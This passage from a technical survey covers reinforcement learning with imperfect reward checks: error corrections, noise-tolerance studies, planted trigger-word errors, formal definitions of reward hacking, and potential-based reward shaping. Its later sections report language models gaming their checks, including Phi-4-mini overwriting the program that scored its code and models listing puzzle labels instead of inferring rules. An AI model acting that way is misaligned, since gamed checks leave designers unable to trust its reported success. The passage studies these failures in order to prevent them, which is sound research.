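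Cai and colleagues also used artificial errors, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, to compare the corrections with training on clean rewards. They report that both corrections brought mathematics scores close to those from clean rewards. The largest differences were outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 73.9% of a set of school science questions correctly before training, and the same share after training on clean rewards. Its score fell to 43.9% after training on uncorrected rewards, but was 73.8% with the backward correction and 74.2% with the forward one.

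In theory, a J of 0.7 should only slow learning, which doesn't explain such a large loss. The theory also doesn't explain why the corrections help so much, because if the errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average. The backward correction mainly strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and the forward correction subtracts a constant. But the corrected runs also stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation, which may account for part of the improvement.

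The corrections also helped when the errors weren't random. In another test, the check rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it from 20.3% to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

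The forward correction is easier to use when the error rates are uncertain. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and artificial errors, the forward correction's results changed little when Cai and colleagues supplied an FNR somewhat above or below the true 20%. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because that made J too small and the corrected rewards too large.

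### Conflicting evidence on how much noise is tolerable

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) report that language models can learn well from noisy rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but these papers studied different errors. The figures for the first two come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

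| Source | What was wrong with the reward | Result compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Every reward reversed on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | All rewards in a group reversed, for up to 15% of groups | Best score on separate programming tasks within 2 points |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 10% of individual attempts given the wrong reward | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
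| Zhu and Kang | A wrong answer in the key for every mathematics question | 8.5 to 10.0 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database-query tasks | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

In the programming experiments, a program drew new errors each time the agent returned to a task. A task whose rewards were reversed on one visit would probably get correct ones on the next, so the errors tended to average out. The gap formula also suggests why errors in individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups. Reversing a group's rewards changes the direction of its update but not the spread of the rewards. When successes are rare, errors in individual attempts increase that spread, which slows learning further.

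A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time. It rejects every correct answer, so the TPR for that question is zero, and it accepts any attempt that repeats the key's mistake. If 30% of the failed attempts repeat it, J is −0.3 for that question. This is a systematic error because the agent can learn to give the key's wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang made this especially easy by taking their wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model they trained. The model was already inclined to make these mistakes, and its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one. After training with the wrong key, it did no better on the tests than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

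They also found a flaw in earlier evidence that models can learn from wrong answers. In a set of supposedly incorrect answers from earlier work, 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form. Removing these left 12,769 problems for the experiment in the table.

The damage increased with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training methods, including the forward correction with the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and none consistently beat ordinary group-relative training. The forward correction didn't reliably help with the human errors in the database tasks either. It assumes one average error rate and can't identify which questions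 have a negative J.

The tolerance that Lv and colleagues found is more surprising, because reversing every reward on a question gives that question a J of −1. A likely explanation is that good methods work across many questions, whereas errors are many and unrelated. The 60% of questions with correct rewards would then reinforce a shared skill, while the other 40% would reinforce unrelated errors. Gupta and Joshi report that learning stopped when half the questions had reversed rewards.

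The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although the average J was still 0.4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models often earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems.

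That result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and Kang, since a model can improve and still finish well below one trained on correct answers. The wrong keys may also have included some correct answers. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer their checker rejected, which could have been a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Designers should therefore be cautious about applying a tolerance figure from a random-error experiment to a real check. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also used language models as checkers, whose errors occurred naturally. The best score was 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a thirty-billion-parameter one.

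### Improvement from uninformative rewards

A rising score doesn't show that the reward contains information about success. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards improved some models' mathematics scores. Zhu and Kang report that the same paper found gains of up to 24 points on one mathematics test from rewarding answers labelled as incorrect. Some of those answers were actually correct, but this can't explain the gains from random rewards, which have a J of zero.

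Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out reasoning patterns the models had already learned from text. Rewarding those patterns can work without checking the answer. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to", and the model reached more than 70% on mathematics, close to its score after training with correct rewards.

The effect depends on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards did not meaningfully improve Llama3.1-8B in mathematics, or either of the two models tested on difficult logic problems. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, a check with a J of zero raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

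To find out whether an agent learns anything from a check, a designer can train a second copy of the agent with random rewards, given at the same overall rate as rewards from the check. If the task requires a particular output format, the designer can train a third copy with rewards for the format alone. The check is useful only if the agent trained with it truly succeeds at more tasks outside the training set than any other copy does.

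## What happens when the agent can learn to trigger the errors

Youden's index predicts the outcome of training only if the check's errors are random. An agent that can trigger those errors at will may learn to fail the task even if the check was nearly perfect when training began.

### A trick that the average hides

Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the check accepts 80% of those. In another 1%, the agent skips the task and uses a trick that always passes the check, such as leaving open a window full of labelled buttons. The remaining 79% are ordinary failures, and the check rejects all of them.

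This check would look excellent in an audit. The trick accounts for one failure in 80, so the FPR is 1.25% and J is about 0.79. About 94% of the rewards go to real successes. But the trick earns an average reward of 1, while correct work earns 0.8.

Suppose the weight of each behaviour grows exponentially with its reward. After time t the weights are

correct: 0.20 × e^(0.8t), trick: 0.01 × e^t, ordinary failures: 0.79

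and each behaviour's share of attempts is its weight divided by the total. The trick starts at a twentieth of the weight of correct work and gains on it by a factor of e^(0.2t). It draws level when t = ln 20 / 0.2, or about 15.

| Time | Correct | Trick | Pass rate | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 17% | 1.25% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 83% | 11% | 77% | 65% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 85% | 99.6% | −0.20 |
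| 15 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% | −0.20 |
| 25 | 12% | 88% | 98% | 100% | −0.20 |

The pass rate rises throughout, but true success peaks just before time 6 and then falls. Under this update rule, the share of correct attempts s changes at a rate of s(1 − s) × J, so it rises while J is positive and falls while J is negative. But J has to be calculated with the current FPR. The starting FPR soon stops applying because ordinary failures disappear, leaving the trick as the only kind of failure.

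The trick overtakes correct work only because the check rejects some correct attempts. If every correct attempt passed, both behaviours would earn a reward of 1, and the trick would stay a twentieth as common as correct work, or about 5% of attempts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states the general result that, under updates of this type, equally rewarded answers to the same question keep their starting odds relative to each other.

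A KL penalty limits how far this process goes. When the penalty has weight β, the agent that maximises the penalised reward has the same shares as the table at time 1/β. Its true success rate is therefore 83% at a weight of 0.2 and 12% at a weight of 0.04.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an otherwise exact check on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the right answers, they could reward the agent using the faulty check and still measure its true success.

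They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using DAPO, a variant of group-relative training. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model attempted 64 new problems four times each.

In some runs, random errors flipped the verdict on 20% or 50% of successes or of failures. In others, the check rejected correct answers in a certain format or language. Systematic false positives came from two types of check, one that accepted any number within a given distance of the right answer and one that accepted any response containing a chosen word.

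Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, the check makes almost no errors throughout. In delayed training, true success stays below the ideal curve but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, true success rises and then levels off well below the ideal level. In a collapse, true success eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 500 new problems after training.

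| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact check | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of failures at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of successes at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without one | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
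| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors did less damage than the systematic false positives, but "delayed" understates their effect in some runs. When the check randomly rejected half of its successes, OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points below its result with the exact check. The general pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

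### Why false negatives mostly cost time

A check that rejects correct answers in one format still rewards them in another. The agent first learns to avoid the rejected format and then improves at the task.

Egashira and colleagues took this to an extreme by rejecting every answer in English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, but the few that passed were enough to shift the agent's behaviour. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both models then learned arithmetic, but after a longer delay than with the format rules. The measure of true success checked only the number, so their answers could count as correct even though they would be a poor result for a designer who wanted readable English.

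False negatives can block learning altogether if no correct response passes the check. If a check rejects every answer in a domain, the agent gets no signal there, just as it gets none from a help article with a sentence that no screen can match. More training on those tasks won't help, although skills learned on other tasks may carry over.

### Why "Certainly" stalled learning and "python" destroyed it

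With the tolerant check, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, which left almost no learning signal. True success levelled off but did not collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did worse. It could already produce nearly correct answers, and its success fell during training under every tolerance except the smallest.

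The trigger words also raised the FPR, but their effects on arithmetic differed greatly. The agent learned a whole way of responding to go with each word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. Responses beginning with "Certainly" mostly continued with ordinary step-by-step working, so the agent kept much of its skill. With "python", the agent wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one case, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

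To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the attempts that contain t

A* is the group-relative advantage computed from true success instead of the check's result. In the earlier group of four with one success, the success has an A* of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is 0.58 if it appears in the success and one failure, and −0.58 if it appears in two failures. A positive value means attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average.

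They then tested three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's responses before training. They ran a separate training run for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. These four phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase that always passes | Share at the start | Conditional advantage | True success after training | What the agent learned |
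|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Correct working that uses the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Correct working that uses the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct working without the phrase |

A common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse. A rarer one did little harm, because correct answers earned the same reward and displaced it. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were fairly rare, and then training stalled. Each phrase was tested in only one run, and 18 runs stopped before the planned 300 steps. Egashira and colleagues also saw complete collapse when the false positive rate was very low at first, so a low starting rate does not guarantee safety.

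A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" produced an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, true success no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's success fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to ideal and the agent didn't exploit the word at all, because correct work was rewarded every time.

The one-sided tolerance experiment shows most clearly why an initial error rate can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted answers in half, so that the check accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The new check made strictly fewer errors, so its FPR was lower and its J higher, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to one-sided errors pulling the agent's answers steadily away from the right one, whereas errors on both sides leave the answers centred on it.

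### What true labels can repair

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty check with the exact one at regular intervals. When the faulty check alone would have caused a plateau, using the exact check once every ten steps was mostly enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by "python", and they had to use the exact check every other step to prevent it.

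Even then, the agent usually kept the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so the faulty check accepted everything and no longer influenced the updates. All the useful learning came from the steps that used the exact check. If a designer went back to the faulty check alone, the agent would already be able to satisfy it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some outside source of truth is necessary to tell whether a check is accepting wrong answers. Two worlds could have the same check and the same agent, with every accepted answer correct in one world and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the check's verdicts, so it produces the same record in both worlds, and no analysis of that record can tell them apart. A designer may recognise a suspicious answer in the logs, but that judgement uses knowledge that the check didn't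 supply.

They also give the condition for reward to rise while true success falls. Assume the check never rejects a correct answer, and let p be the pass rate and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. True success is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the success lost as wrong answers make up more of the accepted group, and the right side is the success gained because more answers pass. Which side is larger can change during a run. In a simulated choice task, true success improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

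Moya and colleagues tested a remedy on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary group-relative training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

The remedy uses true labels for some of the accepted answers. At each update, it finds the direction that would make the labelled errors more common and removes the part of that direction that would affect the pass rate. It then moves the policy the opposite way. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was labelled, and 95.2% when a quarter were. This task had a single obvious trick, so a few labels could represent all the errors. An agent with many unrelated tricks would probably need more labels.

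### When a proxy can be hacked

The experiments don't settle whether a careful designer could find a proxy that is safe however training proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mostly negative answer. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

B has a higher average proxy reward than A, but a lower average true reward.

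If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make true performance worse.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot cannot choose at random which rooms to clean.

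That safety disappears if the robot can randomize its choices. Suppose robot A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 10% of the time. Its proxy reward is 0.1 and its true reward is 1.1. Robot B cleans the attic 20% of the time and does nothing else, so both its rewards are 0.2. B gets the higher proxy reward, although A does far more cleaning.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies include a region in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable there, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards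 point in the same direction, some small step increases one and decreases the other. The problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy.

For a finite list of policies, however, such as ten saved versions of an agent, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but gives a different ranking from the true reward, as long as the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this last condition to correct the theorem.

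Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their definition of hackability is very strict because it assumes nothing about how training searches for better policies. Suppose a check gives 1 to every correct attempt, 0.1 to a trick and 0 to other failures. An agent maximising this reward would learn to do the task. But the check is still hackable under their definition, because a policy with 19% correct attempts and 20% tricks scores 0.21, while a policy with 20% correct attempts and no tricks scores 0.20. They note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

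Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition applies to proxies that correlate with true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the check that gives a trick 0.1 is safe, but the check in the opening example is hackable because maximising it takes true success from 20% to zero.

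### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm later.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, because the frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with the environment's rules. A reward is a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the solid and has to move along it. This new direction still increases the proxy reward but may decrease the true reward.

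In the opening example, the three coordinates are the shares of correct attempts, tricks and ordinary failures. They add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. The angle between the proxy and true success is about 71 degrees. Moving straight along the proxy's direction takes ordinary failures from 79% to zero, while correct attempts rise from 20% to 46% and tricks from 1% to 54%. The policy is then on the edge of the triangle, where it can earn more reward only by replacing correct attempts with tricks, so true success falls to zero. True success peaks at 46% here, compared with 83% in the exponential model, because the two methods take different paths.

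To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments with random pairs of proxy and true rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't predict how often real checks fail. A smaller angle between the proxy and true reward made a decline less likely.

The theory also gives a stopping rule. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Here, training would stop at the edge, with 46% true success.

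The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it is pessimistic and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also assumes that the designer knows an upper limit for the angle and can estimate the action frequencies. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee fails. For a large language model, the action frequencies cover an enormous number of possible responses, so auditing saved versions of the agent is a more practical way to decide when to stop.

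### Learned hacking in language models

Language models have also found errors that nobody planted, such as the judge that accepted "Solution" as an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe several more cases. In one set of logic puzzles, the model had to infer a rule from labelled examples, but the check tested only whether the rule labelled those examples correctly. Trained models began listing the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In training, the measured reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250.

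Giving the agent access to the checking program creates a more serious weakness. When researchers let Phi-4-mini overwrite the program that scored its code, it eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. The hacking failed at first and became less frequent, but it later returned and succeeded. A designer who saw only the early decline might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

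The habit can also come from earlier training. In another experiment, researchers trained six models on a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained hacking. When the models then went through reinforcement learning, two began to hack within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

Li and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as showing that reward hacking learned on a developer's production tasks can generalise into broader misalignment. If so, a faulty check may cause harm well beyond the tasks that use it, and success rates on those tasks won't reveal that harm.

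### Why some leaky checks did little harm

These cases seem to conflict with Zhang's experiment, in which leaky code tests produced many false rewards but no measurable loss on new tasks. One difference is that the errors in Zhang's experiment were already in the tests, while many studies of hacking in code give the agent something to attack, such as an evaluator it can rewrite.

Wrong programs that pass such tests also get no more reward than correct ones, so the agent has no reason to prefer them unless they are easier to produce. This depends on the check accepting nearly all correct work. In the opening example, the check rejected a fifth of correct attempts, which was enough to make the trick more rewarding.

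A rare trick also spreads more slowly than the exponential model suggests, because an ordinary policy-gradient update reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how often the agent tries it. If the policy has one parameter for each behaviour, the average initial update to that parameter is proportional to the behaviour's share of attempts times its reward minus the average reward. This is 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.17) = 0.126 for correct work and 0.01 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.0083 for the trick. The update therefore reinforces correct work about fifteen times as strongly at first, although correct work receives less reward per attempt. The trick should still take over eventually, but the designer may finish training long before then.

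Another reason is that leaks in code tests tend to differ from task to task. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right product and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

When a different wrong answer was rewarded for each problem, the share of rewards going to wrong answers fell from about 13% before training to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. Results varied widely across these ten runs, and one run with a share of 56% accounts for much of the average. At the next higher learning rate, wrong answers received a far larger share of the rewards in all ten shared-answer runs.

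Sharing matters because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. Suppose the agent tries a trick equally often on all tasks, which all have the same pass rate V, and a share u of the tasks accept it. An accepted trick scores 1 − V above the average and a rejected one scores V below it, so its average advantage is

u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Training encourages a trick that works on 30% of tasks when the pass rate is 17%, but discourages it once the pass rate exceeds 30%. A trick that works on every task keeps its advantage until every attempt passes. The general formula that Li and colleagues derive also includes how strongly an update on one task affects another. The formula is only approximate, and in their experiments a high enough learning rate made wrong answers spread even when they were accepted on just one problem.

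Zhang also used small models and short runs, which can hide a weakness. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the check were exact. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a model judge. Agents took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two, so a 50-step run would have revealed none of the eight.

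An audit should therefore sort the accepted failures by what they have in common. In the earlier audit, 80 of the 200 labelled acceptances were failures. If these were 80 unrelated failures, training would have little to amplify. If the agent left the same window open in 20 of them, the designer should deliberately leave it open on a range of tasks and see how often the check passes. If attempts with the window open pass more often than correct work on most of the tasks, the designer should repair that error first, even if it accounts for only 1% of attempts. In the multiplication experiments, the choice between two repairs that removed the same number of errors changed true accuracy by up to 38 points.

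## Adding the check as a bonus without changing the goal

When the proxy check supplies the whole reward, the agent keeps any reward it gets from a wrong verdict. A designer who can observe true success at least occasionally can instead reward true success and use the check only for a bonus along the way. However, the agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of doing the task.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

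In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

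The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short track. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. With no limit on the number of moves, the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

### Paying for changes in potential

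Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full.

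To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses for an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total also approaches −Φ(s₀) in an attempt that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ shrinks to zero.

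The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. If the starting state is random, each policy's average total falls by the average potential of the starting states, according to a lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The ranking of policies stays the same, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

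On Klassen's track, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now has an extra penalty of 3. A round trip loses 2 in total, as it would without the bonus.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the agent can again earn reward by going in loops. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. Without the γ in the bonus, it gains 1 and then loses 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9, so each loop earns 0.1. With the γ, it gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which is again discounted to 0.9, so the loop earns nothing.

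Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form of bonus that preserves the best policy whatever the environment's rules. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that people often read too much into this result. Other bonuses can preserve the best policy in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that they do.

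### A four-sentence instruction

Suppose an agent follows an article with four sentences. The potential is the share of sentences that currently pass the object-match check, and γ is 1. When a sentence starts to pass, the potential rises by 0.25 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.25. If the agent undoes the step and the sentence no longer passes, it loses 0.25. When the attempt ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses any bonus it still has. An inspector then gives a true reward of 1 if the task is done.

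| What happens in the attempt | Bonuses held before the end | Repaid at the end | True reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds and passes all four sentences | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent succeeds, but the check wrongly rejects one sentence | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent passes two sentences and gives up | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent passes two, undoes and repeats the second ten times, then gives up | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
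| The agent fails, but all four sentences pass by accident | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The total equals the true reward in every row. An agent gains nothing by looping, the bonus from a false pass is later subtracted, and a wrongly rejected sentence does not reduce a successful agent's final total.

### Why the final potential must be zero

Whether the bonus cancels out depends on a rule that the original paper left unclear. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can finish in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

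The same thing can happen with the four-sentence article if the agent keeps its final potential. Suppose one policy truly succeeds 30% of the time and passes two sentences on average, for a total of 0.8 (0.3 from success and 0.5 from bonuses). Another never succeeds, but the check wrongly passes all four of its sentences, for a total of 1. Training would favour the second policy. If the bonuses are subtracted at the end, the totals become 0.3 and 0.

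Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last bonus to zero, instead of the last potential. That doesn't work because the agent still keeps the bonuses it collected before the last step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the final potentials can all equal some constant other than zero, because every attempt then ends with the same extra amount. With discounting, that amount's value would depend on how long the attempt took.

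The rule also applies when software cuts an attempt short. If the agent has passed three sentences when it reaches a limit of 40 actions, the software must subtract 0.75 from its reward at that point. The same screen keeps its usual potential in attempts that continue beyond it. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential from data, the designer has to explicitly set the potential at the end of an attempt to zero, because learning may not produce that value.

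### Without a true reward, nothing is left to learn

The bonus preserves the ranking of policies under the true reward, so the theorem is no substitute for having one. Without the true reward, every row in the table would total zero, every policy would be equally good, and the agent would have nothing to learn from complete attempts.

A designer therefore needs some signal of true success, but it can be rare. For example, an inspector could examine a random 5% of attempts and give a reward of 20 for each success found. All other attempts would get no true reward. A successful attempt would still earn 1 on average, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. But if the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, just one attempt in 400 would get this reward on average, so learning from it alone would be very slow. The bonus can help the agent find successes sooner, but it doesn't show which attempts succeeded.

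If the main reward comes from a script or a model judge, the theorem implies that adding the bonus leaves that reward's errors in place, so an agent that can fool the script or judge still has an incentive to do so.

The 2009 reward for word coverage and few actions has no such protection. Branavan and colleagues used it without a completion reward, and nothing later subtracted what the agent had received. The reward also depends on more than the states the agent visits. Assigning all ten words of a sentence to a click instead of five doubles the score, even though the resulting screen is the same. The reward therefore favours some policies over others even when they do the same thing to the computer. Turning it into a potential would have removed this preference but left the agent with nothing to learn from.

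### A wrong potential costs time

The theorem describes the best policy, and a training run may take a long time to find it. The potential affects how long.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how for Q-learning. This method keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it corrects one estimate:

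Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the step size. Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. If both have the same experiences, both make the same corrections.

Suppose a move raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.5 and earns no true reward, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. The first learner starts with estimates of zero, so the term in brackets is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. The second starts with estimates of 0.25 and 0.5, so its term is 0 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Both raise their estimate by 0.025. Their updates match in this way at every step, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). If the learners compare actions only by the differences between their estimates, they also choose actions in the same way, because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state.

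A potential is therefore a starting guess, which the agent has to correct through experience where it is wrong. Suppose a false pass gives a dead-end screen a potential of 0.5, and the agent could instead reach a screen worth 0.25. The dead-end screen offers 27 actions, about the average number of choices in the Windows task, and all 27 end the attempt with no reward. In the learner without the bonus, each action's estimate starts at 0.5 and loses a tenth of its value each time the agent tries it. Each estimate takes seven tries to fall below 0.25, and all 27 must do so before the dead-end screen looks worse than the alternative, so the agent wastes 189 tries on one false pass.

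Potentials that are too low can do more harm. An agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn the best route there. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the starting estimates are below the true values, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. This is because an agent with high estimates lowers them for each action it tries and then moves on to another, whereas one with low estimates may keep repeating the first action that gives a tolerable result. A check that rejects the right screens can therefore delay the first success.

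The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would earn from each state. As Klassen notes, every state is then worth zero to the best policy once the bonus is included. The best action has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Designers can't usually calculate this potential, but they can approximate it. One of the test tasks in the slides is a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential after n flags is

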